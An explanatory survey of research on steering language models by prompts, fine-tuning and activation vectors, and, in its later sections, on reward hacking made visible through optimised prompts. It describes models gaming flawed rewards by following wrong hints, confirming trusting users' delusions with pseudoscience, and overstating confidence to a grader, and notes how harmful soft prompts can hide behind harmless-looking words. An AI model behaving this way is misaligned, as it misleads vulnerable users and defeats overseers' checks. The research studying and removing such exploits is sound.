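
*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. The models were versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 2 and 9 billion weights, that had already been trained to follow instructions. Each test set had 500 concepts, taken from the labels of features found in the models by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into many separate features. The concepts include the Golden Gate Bridge and code with syntax errors, so they are closer to topics than to personality traits.

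For each concept, a language model wrote a prompt that was placed before the user's instruction. The wording was not optimised. The fine-tuned models received no such prompt but were trained on 72 answers by GPT-4o mini that contained the concept.

The comparison also covered activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations during generation instead of adding text to its input. The vector usually points from activations without the target concept towards activations with it, and a multiplier sets its strength.

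A language model judged each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how relevant it was to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept gets 0, and so does one that discusses the concept but ignores the instruction.

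| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, not optimised | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | Not tested | 0.68 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Best activation steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Prompting ranked first on average, followed by the fine-tuning methods. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it is a borderline case because it trains small edits to the model's hidden vectors and leaves the weights unchanged.

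Prompting's lead over LoReFT comes entirely from the larger model, Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-2B the two methods tied, and full fine-tuning was close behind. Prompting scored much higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, probably because larger models follow instructions better. LoRA scored slightly lower on the 9B model. Even the best score is only about half of the maximum of 2.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that the comparison can seem unfair because developers had trained these models to follow prompts. That is a fair complaint on behalf of activation steering, but the training also explains the result. Prompting for a concept uses an ability already in the weights, whereas with LoRA the model has to learn the behaviour from 72 examples.

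They also question the concept labels. When they relabelled the features with tags from Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", steering with these features came close to the LoRA score in AxBench. Prompting also improved and stayed ahead, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better. The judge also made errors, sometimes giving a concept score of 0 to answers that clearly matched the label. A small trial with Danish students found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

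### Steering that imitates a prompt

Later methods have scored higher than AxBench's prompts on AxBench's own metric. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained activation steering to copy a prompt's effect on the model's activations. They ran the model on the same answer with and without the steering prompt and recorded how its activations differed at each token. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary activation steering adds the same vector at every token.

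Their method, A-PSR, therefore learns a vector $z$ for each layer and a rule for how much of it to add at each token. If $A$ is the token's activation, the new activation is

$$A + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A \cdot w + b)\, z$$

where $w$ and $b$ are trained, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference from the activations that the prompt produced. In one test with a prompt for sycophancy, the imitation was closer to the original prompt's activations, from the tenth layer on, than other prompts with the same aim were.

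The table gives AxBench scores on one concept set per model. It includes newer versions of LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS, an objective that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, not optimised | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| LoReFT with RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

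With a better training objective, LoRA outscored the prompt on the small model, so AxBench's original ranking partly reflected how the fine-tuning was done. On the larger model, LoRA still scored far below the prompt. A-PSR beat the prompt on both models because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on Gemma-2-2B they were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested three personality traits, which were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, a language model wrote instructions to use as prompts, again without optimisation. For a fair comparison, they set A-PSR's strength so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. Trait expression, scored from 0 to 100, was 91.5 with prompts and 92.5 with A-PSR on Llama-3.2-3B, 95.7 and 96.4 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 71.6 and 83.9 on Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts already scored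 close to the maximum on both Llama models, so another method had little room to improve on them.

Prompts had a clearer advantage on formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them when they were in the prompt and 71.9% with A-PSR. Some of these instructions ask for a specific number of sections, which a prompt can state but a single learned vector for "multiple sections" cannot. Combining a prompt with steering worked better than a prompt alone. With a version that steers only one layer, the same model followed 93.1% of the instructions.

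Steering may not need to act on the whole answer. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's vector can give an attention head exactly the output that an extra prompt token would give. The result holds for a single layer with the other vectors fixed. In their tests on four models and five tasks, steering at one token often kept much of the control and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

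### What else changes in the answer

A method can make a model express a trait strongly and still make the model worse. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 23 methods on AxBench's concepts and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusals and other areas. On both Gemma models, no activation steering method beat an LLM-written prompt at expressing the concept without causing greater side effects on average. This includes A-PSR, despite its higher AxBench score.

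Their results for Gemma-2-2B show that weight training has a similar drawback. The table gives changes from the unmodified model on the same 0 to 2 scale. The last column shows how much of the gain in overall score remained when the user wrote in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
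|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Prompt from a fixed template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |

LoRA and full fine-tuning expressed the concept more than either prompt did, but their answers were less relevant to the question. LoRA lost nearly three times as much relevance as the LLM-written prompt, and full fine-tuning lost six times as much. The full fine-tuning figure is less certain because it covers only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods. Whether fine-tuning or prompting is better at setting a topic therefore depends on how much relevance the user will give up.

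The prompt that a language model wrote for the particular concept gained more than the fixed template and lost much less relevance, so wording evidently matters here. Neither prompt came from a search, and an optimiser that scored prompts on all three measures might improve on both.

Fine-tuning might also improve with more data, while a prompt that just names the concept needs no training examples. On Gemma-2-9B, Yang and colleagues found that LoRA needed a larger share of the training examples than some other methods to get close to its full effect.

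### Control at three levels of detail

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests requests for a particular manner of answering at three levels of detail. For example, "include the word hooray" is a much more specific request than "be enthusiastic".

| Domain | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
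| Personality | Autonomy | Present decisions as self-made | Include "self-authored" |
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | Use celebratory emphasis | Include "hooray" |
| Language features | Redundancy | Paraphrase each point at once | Include "(i.e.," |

Each domain has eight targets at each level, with 30 test questions per target. The researchers rewrote the questions so they wouldn't hint at the target. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used a language model to score the answers from 0 to 4 for the target, relevance and fluency, and again combined the scores with a harmonic mean.

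The prompts followed AxBench's method and were not optimised. One version contained only the instruction, and the other added three randomly chosen examples, each with an answer that fitted the target and one that didn't. The comparison included no fine-tuned model, so the results show how well prompts set a trait but not whether fine-tuning would do it better. The table averages the scores over the three models and three domains.

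| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Best activation steering (RePS) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Xu and colleagues report that control often weakens as targets become more specific. Activation steering followed this pattern, matching the plain prompt on broad traits but mostly failing to produce exact wording. Prompts, however, scored around 3 at every level. They did slightly worse on the broadest targets than on the more specific ones, perhaps because the model and the judge can more easily disagree about what counts as a broad trait such as "autonomy".

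Prompts worked less well in two cases. For exact wording in the sentiment domain, prompts with examples averaged 2.93, compared with 3.39 for broad sentiment targets. The model may leave out a word such as "hooray" in answers where it would be very out of place. For exact wording of language features, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.10 when the prompt had no examples. Adding three examples raised this to 3.15, so the model could produce the wording but did so less reliably from the instruction alone.

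Adding examples didn't always help. On Gemma-2-9B, three examples lowered the score for exact sentiment wording from 2.99 to 2.71. Xu and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 0 to 16 for some targets. On the two broader levels, scores improved mostly with the first few examples, then levelled off. On the most specific level, more examples usually helped less and sometimes made the answers worse.

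They suggest that extra examples introduce accidental surface features, which the model then copies. An instruction to include "hooray" is already complete, so examples add little. But if the examples all happen to be short and mention a party, the model may treat these features as part of the request. Examples help more with a vague target such as enthusiasm, because they show what kind of enthusiasm is wanted. This is consistent with the Bayesian account of prompting, in which every feature of an example is evidence about the task, including features its author didn't intend.

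Each test covered one target in a single exchange, so the results don't show whether a prompted trait would last through a long conversation. None of these studies compared a prompt with fine-tuning on personality traits.

### The best possible prompter

Preferences are harder than topics to put into an instruction. People can often say which of two answers they prefer without being able to state a rule, so developers usually train on their choices. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score $r(x,y)$. Fine-tuning then raises the expected score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

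In *Align-Pro*, Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) examine how close a frozen model can come to this result if a trained prompter rewrites each query. Unlike the prompts in the earlier tests, these rewrites are optimised.

For fine-tuning, let $\pi_F$ be the original model. The ideal fine-tuned model maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_F$, where a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer to the original. The solution is

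$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z^*(x)}\,\pi_F(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z^*(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fine-tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward.

A prompter instead chooses a rewrite $x'$ with probability $\rho(x' \mid x)$, and the frozen model answers the rewrite. The value of a rewrite is the average reward of the answers it leads to, judged against the user's original query:

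$$R(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_F(\cdot \mid x')}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The prompter also has a penalty, for moving away from its initial version $\rho_0$. For each query, it maximises

$$\sum_{x'} \rho(x' \mid x)\left[R(x,x') - \lambda \ln \frac{\rho(x' \mid x)}{\rho_0(x' \mid x)}\right]$$

To find the best $\rho$, define

$$\rho^*(x' \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho_0(x' \mid x)\, e^{R(x,x')/\lambda}$$

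and substitute it into the objective. The sum becomes $\lambda \ln Z(x)$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of $\rho$ from $\rho^*$. The first part doesn't depend on $\rho$, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\rho = \rho^*$.

The two solutions have the same form, but fine-tuning reweights answers while the prompter reweights rewrites. The prompter's expected reward is an average of the values $R(x,x')$, so however small $\lambda$ is, it can't exceed the value for the best available rewrite.

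### A worked example

Suppose a good answer has reward 1 and a bad one has reward 0. The initial prompter chooses between two rewrites with equal probability. Rewrite A, which keeps the original wording, leads to a good answer 30% of the time, and rewrite B does so 70% of the time.

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the prompter multiplies A's probability by $e^{0.3/0.2} \approx 4.5$ and B's by $e^{0.7/0.2} \approx 33.1$. After normalising, it picks B about 88% of the time, so the chance of a good answer is

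$$0.12 \times 0.3 + 0.88 \times 0.7 \approx 0.65$$

A smaller $\lambda$ makes it pick B more often, but the result can never pass 0.7.

Fine-tuning starts from a 30% chance of a good answer on the original query. With $\beta = 0.2$, it multiplies the odds by $e^{1/0.2} \approx 148$, raising them from $0.3/0.7$ to about 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

Trivedi and colleagues split the difference between the two methods into two parts, using the frozen model's reward on the original query as the dividing point:

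$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_F}[r]}_{\Delta_1} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_F}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompter}}[r]}_{\Delta_2}$$

The first part, $\Delta_1$, is what fine-tuning gains over the frozen model. It doesn't involve the prompter, so no choice of rewrites can change it. The second part, $\Delta_2$, is negative when the prompter improves on the original query, which offsets some or all of $\Delta_1$. In the example, $\Delta_1$ is about $0.98 - 0.30 = 0.68$ and $\Delta_2$ is about $0.30 - 0.65 = -0.35$, leaving a gap of 0.33. The best possible choice of rewrites lowers $\Delta_2$ to $-0.40$ and the gap to about 0.28.

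Prompting can also do better than fine-tuning if the penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close enough to the original. The table shows the chance of a good answer for several penalties.

| $\lambda$ or $\beta$ | Prompter | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

With a penalty of 2, the prompter is ahead by 11 points. It has an advantage before training because choosing between the two rewrites at random gives a good answer half the time. When $\beta$ is above about 0.59, fine-tuning scores below 0.7, so a prompter that always picked B would beat it.

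However, equal values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ don't limit the two methods equally, because the penalty on fine-tuning applies to every change in the answers, while the penalty on the prompter applies only to changes in its choice of rewrites. Switching from A to B adds little to the prompter's penalty, even though it changes the answers a great deal. If both methods are allowed the same KL divergence from the original model's answers, ideal fine-tuning always earns at least as much reward as prompting, because the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the highest reward possible at that distance by any method.

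Actual fine-tuning may fall well short of this ideal. In AxBench, LoRA was trained on only 72 examples of each concept, while the prompt could include an explicit request for it. In the example's terms, the prompt was a rewrite with a high $R$, and training had not brought the weights close to $\pi^*$.

The prompter has the opposite problem when every available rewrite is poor. If each one gives a good answer only 1% of the time, the prompter stays at 1%, while ideal fine-tuning with $\beta = 0.2$ reaches 60%.

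### What the bound on the gap shows

Trivedi and colleagues also give an upper bound on the gap between the ideal fine-tuned model and the best prompter. Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward, and let $d_{TV}$ be the total variation distance between two distributions of answers, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. Averaged over queries, the gap is at most

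$$r_{\max}\, d_{TV}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_F(\cdot \mid x)\big) + r_{\max}\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \rho_0}\, d_{TV}\big(\pi_F(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_F(\cdot \mid x')\big) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_0)$$

The first term measures how far fine-tuning moves the answers, and the second measures how much the initial rewrites change them. The third term is subtracted and grows as the trained prompter moves away from its starting point.

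With $r_{\max} = 1$, the expression reaches zero when the prompter's KL divergence equals the sum of the first two terms divided by $\lambda$. Trivedi and colleagues call this amount a budget and suggest that it can be enough for performance similar to RLHF, which is a stronger conclusion than the bound supports.

An upper bound of zero would prove that the prompter had caught up, but the paper doesn't show that the bound ever reaches zero. The values of $\lambda$, $\rho_0$ and the rewards determine the divergence, so one can't choose it freely. The bound is never smaller than the true gap, so it can't reach zero while fine-tuning is still ahead.

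In the worked example with both penalties at 0.2, the three terms are about 0.68, 0.20 and 0.07, which gives a bound of 0.82, while the true gap is 0.33. The budget is about $0.88/0.2 = 4.4$. But if a prompter starts with two equally likely rewrites, its divergence can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which it reaches by always choosing the same one. It can therefore use less than a sixth of the budget, and lowering $\lambda$ makes the budget larger.

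The upper bound on the prompter's reward is more informative. For any set of rewrites, the gap is at least the fine-tuned model's expected reward minus the expected reward of the best rewrite for each query. In the example, this lower bound is 0.28. If some rewrite does as well as fine-tuning, the lower bound is zero or below, and the gap may close.

Prompting can reach close to the maximum reward if the prompter can put a good answer into its rewrite of each query. A single fragment shared by all queries can reach at most the same reward.

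### Align-Pro's results on three datasets

Trivedi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small prompters, Phi-3.5-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and tested them with two frozen models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The queries came from three datasets: UltraFeedback, which has AI feedback on conversations; HelpSteer, which has ratings of helpfulness and related qualities; and Orca, which has answers with detailed explanations. For each combination, GPT-4 compared 100 pairs of answers from the frozen model, one with the prompter and one without. The table gives wins with the prompter, then wins without it; the rest were ties.

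| Prompter and frozen model | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B | 60–24 | 46–37 | 63–26 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B | 65–23 | 67–23 | 63–30 |
| Phi-3.5, Qwen-2.5-7B | 59–27 | 58–27 | 46–46 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qwen-2.5-7B | 56–30 | 59–25 | 59–27 |

The prompter won 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied the other, although the 46–37 win could easily be due to chance. The reward model also gave it higher scores than the frozen model alone, and those scores varied less from answer to answer.

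Align-Pro beat only one baseline, the frozen model without a prompter. The paper reports that Align-Pro came close to the average reward of its target, an RLHF-trained model, but doesn't claim that it matched or exceeded that reward. Trivedi and colleagues didn't test other prompt optimisers because their aim was to study the theory. They also didn't test an untrained prompter, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from optimisation and how much from having a second model expand the query.

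GPT-4, the judge, may have favoured the longer, more detailed queries that the prompter wrote. The prompter was told to rephrase the text "in detail", and GPT-4's instructions listed level of detail among the qualities to reward. In one of the paper's published examples, a question about heart surgery, the frozen model lost partly because the length limit cut off its answer before it reached the disadvantages. That answer also opened by offering a refined version of the text for use by another language model, which suggests that the baseline may have received the rewriting instruction too. If so, the frozen model was sometimes rewriting the question instead of answering it, and the win rates overstate what the prompter added.

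## Can people read and correct what an optimised prompt has learned?

If GPT-4 favoured longer, more detailed answers in the Align-Pro tests, part of the prompter's success came from a flaw in the scoring. Optimisers can exploit such flaws whether they change a prompt or the weights. Reward hacking means scoring well this way instead of doing what the model's designers wanted.

Reinforcement learning stores any exploit it finds in the model's weights, where it is hard to read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, argue that prompt optimisation makes exploits easier to find and remove. The weights stay frozen, so whatever the search learns has to be in the prompt, which is normally in plain English if a language model writes it.

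The usual way to look for reward hacking is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Biddulph and Carroll list several weaknesses of this approach. Some models answer without written reasoning, and others may reason in text that people can't follow. A model also doesn't need to write down a decision it can make while producing a single token. Reasoning appears one task at a time, so nobody can check in advance what the model will do on a rare query. And finding an exploit in the reasoning doesn't provide a way to remove it. A system prompt, by contrast, is a single text that people can read and edit before anyone uses the model.

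### Three tasks with flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll tested the idea with GEPA, a method in which a language model revises the prompt after reading scored answers. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards and compared GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards.

The first task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. Half the questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favoured following the hint if there was one and answering correctly otherwise. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, 40 with hints and 40 without. If we ignore wrong guesses that happen to match a hint, its results would be as follows:

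| Strategy | Answers that earn the reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hints | 40 | 80 |
| Follow the hints | 90 | 40 |

Following the hints more than doubles the reward and halves the accuracy.

In the second task, simulated users asked about mistaken or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that their tiles were tracking them. Each user came with "memories" of past conversations that showed whether the user tended to trust AI advice or check it. The reward favoured agreeing with trusting users, so the highest-scoring strategy was to work out which users were trusting and confirm only those users' delusions.

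In the third task, the model had to build chains of words in which each neighbouring pair forms a phrase, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice"). It also had to criticise its own chain. A language model graded the work and could read the criticism. Admitting a weak link could therefore lower the score, which rewarded confident claims that every link was sound.

### Exploits in prompts and in reasoning

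Biddulph and Carroll compared prompted and trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates. A clear majority of the GEPA prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit. On all three tasks, the trained models' reasoning described it less consistently.

The difference was especially clear with the trusting and sceptical users. One GEPA prompt told the model to look through each user's history first. If the user consulted professionals or checked facts, the model should treat the suspicion as a delusion or a stress reaction. If the user acted on advice "without review", it should treat the suspicion as objectively true. The prompt also supplied psychological terms to use with sceptical users and talk of surveillance and quantum effects to use with trusting ones. By contrast, the trained models' reasoning only sometimes revealed that they didn't share a user's belief,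 and very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to how trusting they were.

The tasks in this comparison favoured prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them. Cheating on a programming task usually takes some planning, which tends to appear in the model's reasoning, so prompts may have a smaller advantage on such tasks.

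A readable prompt can also mislead readers about which instructions matter. The GEPA prompt for the second task had detailed rules about bold type, headings and the order of paragraphs. Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that automatically removes the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to the reward. It removed nearly all of the formatting rules and kept the instructions for sorting users. Someone reading the original prompt could have spent most of their time on text that made no difference to the score.

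### Deleting the exploit

Once an exploit is in the text, an editor can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the instructions that described reward hacking and leave the rest. The models then generally exploited the reward less often. Their scores fell on the flawed reward and rose on the intended task. Biddulph and Carroll also report that the edited prompts kept the legitimate improvements from optimisation. In the example with 100 questions, a perfect edit would move the model from the second row of the table to the first.

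Whether an instruction is legitimate can depend on the test, though. The shortened and edited prompt for the second task told the model to say that there is no scientific evidence, cite causes such as stress and fatigue, and give advice such as seeking therapy. These instructions work when every user has a mistaken or speculative belief, but they would produce bad advice for someone whose phone really did contain spyware. An editor therefore also has to consider queries outside the test.

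Sometimes the edited prompt still caused some of the exploitation. Biddulph and Carroll found three kinds of remnant.

- Worked examples could demonstrate the exploit even after the editor had deleted the instruction to use it.
- Some of the misleading hints were fake Python scripts that appeared to grade the answer. A prompt that called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often.
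- In the conversations about delusions, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm the user's belief with pseudoscience.

In these cases the model still exploited the reward less than it had with the unedited prompt. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could probably spot such passages, since each optimisation run produces only one prompt to check. But the instruction to use jargon looks stylistic, and its effect becomes clear only when the model answers a user who has a delusion.

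### Narrowing the gap with a trained teacher

On two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt matched the reward of the model trained with reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. GEPA also makes a few large changes to a prompt, while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the weights and so may find strategies that GEPA misses.

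To narrow the gap, they first trained a model by reinforcement learning, then gave GEPA examples of that model's answers, so that GEPA could try to describe a successful strategy instead of discovering one. This raised the reward of GEPA's prompts but closed only part of the gap. The examples helped even when they left out the trained model's reasoning, so the method might also work with a teacher that doesn't reason in readable text.

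The same procedure could help researchers study an already trained model. If a prompt makes the original model behave like the trained one, the prompt may describe what the trained model learned. If the original model still earns less reward with the prompt than the trained model does, the description is incomplete, and the missing part could include an exploit. Even equal rewards wouldn't prove that both models use the same strategy, because different strategies can earn the same reward.

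Biddulph and Carroll also suggest using prompt optimisation to check a reward before training on it. If the optimised prompt tells the model to follow hints, developers would know to remove accidental hints from the training data. For the word chains, they could hide the model's commentary from the grader. Optimised prompts can also reveal harmless features of a reward. In the conversations about delusions, the prompts often told the model to send sceptical users to mental health professionals, because the reward for those users required a suggestion to talk to a human.

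### Problems that leave no trace in the prompt

An optimised prompt that doesn't mention an exploit doesn't show that the model behaves well, because optimisation only has to add instructions for behaviour the model doesn't already show. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model was asked to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism at all. It was already exploiting the grader, so optimisation didn't have to add the exploit to the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. Developers testing a reward this way may therefore need to start with a model that doesn't already exploit it.

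A search can also miss an exploit that weight training would find. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, simulated 32 real regulations with loopholes that authorities had later closed. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes. The best of three searches that left the weights unchanged found 54% with the same number of attempts. None of these searches was GEPA, and the difference is modest, but the result is a reason not to treat an optimised prompt that shows no exploit as proof that the reward is safe to train on.

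Optimisation can do damage by removing instructions as well as by adding them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system in which a software fault had reversed some of the reference labels. One contract lacked required tax clauses but was labelled compliant. When the model correctly reported the missing clauses, the scoring program counted this as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt to improve the score. Someone who read only the final prompt would have found nothing suspicious, because the deletion was visible only when compared with the earlier version.

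This fault was accidental, but *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows that deliberately corrupted feedback can also make an optimiser produce a harmful prompt.

Some damage is obvious to anyone who reads the prompt. In an early prototype of another system Wahi describes, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer had the right format, so the program gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. These scores were slightly closer to the human ratings than the judge's own had been, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the program selected the broken prompt as the best one. A person found the problem by inspecting the prompt.

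### The nearest words to a soft prompt

A soft prompt can't be read in this way because it consists of vectors. The simplest attempt to translate it replaces each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is nearest. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the result "inscrutable gibberish" in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*. Using those tokens as a text prompt also loses all of the soft prompt's improvement.

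Patel and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a readable version. It should be faithful, meaning that it does what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand it. A version can easily meet one requirement without the other. A fluent but unfaithful version is the more dangerous failure because it gives the reader false confidence.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how unfaithful the nearest words can be. They chose a text that had nothing to do with the task, such as an instruction for a different task or a random sentence from a large collection. They then trained a soft prompt $P$ to do the task while staying close to the embeddings $E$ of that text, by minimising

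$$\ell(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert P - E\rVert^2}{L}$$

where $\ell(P)$ is the loss on the task, $L$ is the number of vectors and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the text pulls on them. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, averaged over 62 unrelated texts. The last column measures how closely the nearest words matched the chosen text.

| Task | Accuracy without the constraint | Accuracy with it | Match with the unrelated text |
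|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer to a question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The soft prompts lost at most two points of accuracy, although their nearest words described something other than the task. Those words could even contradict the task. For example, a prompt that made the model classify a review's sentiment could read as an instruction to reverse the sentiment.

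This is possible because many different vectors share the same nearest token, much as 1.6 and 2.4 both round to 2. Training can move a vector a long way in a useful direction without changing its nearest token. Many trained vectors in Lester and colleagues' experiments stayed nearest to the answer word they started from, but this may reflect where they started more than what they do.

The mismatch was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training leads to fluent but false readings. But someone could use the same method to hide a harmful soft prompt behind harmless words. The mismatch was easier to produce with larger models and longer prompts. With a prompt of only four vectors, it was hard to match the chosen text without losing accuracy.

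Restricting the search to real tokens makes a prompt faithful, since the model receives exactly the words a person reads, but it doesn't make the prompt understandable. Patel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find five-token prompts that made DistilGPT2, another small model from 2019, classify film reviews. Accuracy was 81%, and one of the prompts was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". When they added a penalty for perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, accuracy fell to 71% and the sample prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely".

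Penalising perplexity reduced accuracy without making the sampled prompts any easier to understand, so the results don't establish the fundamental trade-off between performance and readability that Patel and colleagues see in them. Low perplexity is a poor stand-in for meaning. For example, one 15-token prompt found with the penalty consisted mostly of the word "Manager".

### Training a translator

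Researchers have recently looked for better translations of soft prompts than the nearest words. InSPEcT, a method from 2024, takes the activations that a soft prompt produces in one layer of a model and copies them into another layer while the model is processing a request to describe a task. The model then continues the text. This needs no training, but the result depends heavily on the choice of layers. Most choices produce nonsense, and a model with 32 layers has 1,024 pairs to test.

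Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a translator instead. They trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for hundreds of language tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and paired each one with the task's written instructions. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model with LoRA to produce the instructions from the vectors. They tested the translator on soft prompts for new tasks, using its translations as text prompts.

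The soft prompts averaged 0.70 and the translations 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with the reference answers. The translations kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task.

The translations performed almost as well as the tasks' own instructions, so translation errors aren't the main reason for the low score. Even a perfect copy of those instructions would have scored far below the soft prompts, so most of what the vectors contribute must be missing from the instructions. Part of it may be the exact form of the answers, since the scale penalises extra words.

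Some translations were accurate. For film reviews with two classes, the translator wrote an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative. For reviews with five classes, however, it wrote an equally fluent but wrong instruction to decide whether a sentence was an invitation, a request to retweet or general information. The wording alone does not reveal the error, so a user would have to test the translation on the task. Even a good score would show only that the text is useful, not that it describes everything the vectors do.

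Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator learned to describe what a task is, but not how the soft prompt solves it. This seriously limits its use for finding exploits. If a soft prompt had learned to follow misleading hints, a translator trained on ordinary task instructions might report only that the task was to answer multiple-choice questions. Kongsomjit and colleagues propose training on tasks made up of known smaller steps, so that a translator could learn to describe those steps too.

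### From an instruction to its effect

A text prompt avoids the translation problem, but the reader still has to predict how the model will respond to it. Even the order of two instructions can matter. In one of Wahi's systems, a prompt told the model to use tools that weren't available, so the model got stuck in loops. The developers added a polite instruction at the end not to use tools, but the model kept following the earlier one. The loops stopped only when they moved the new instruction to the top of the relevant section and stated that it took priority. A human reader would have understood the intended behaviour from either version.

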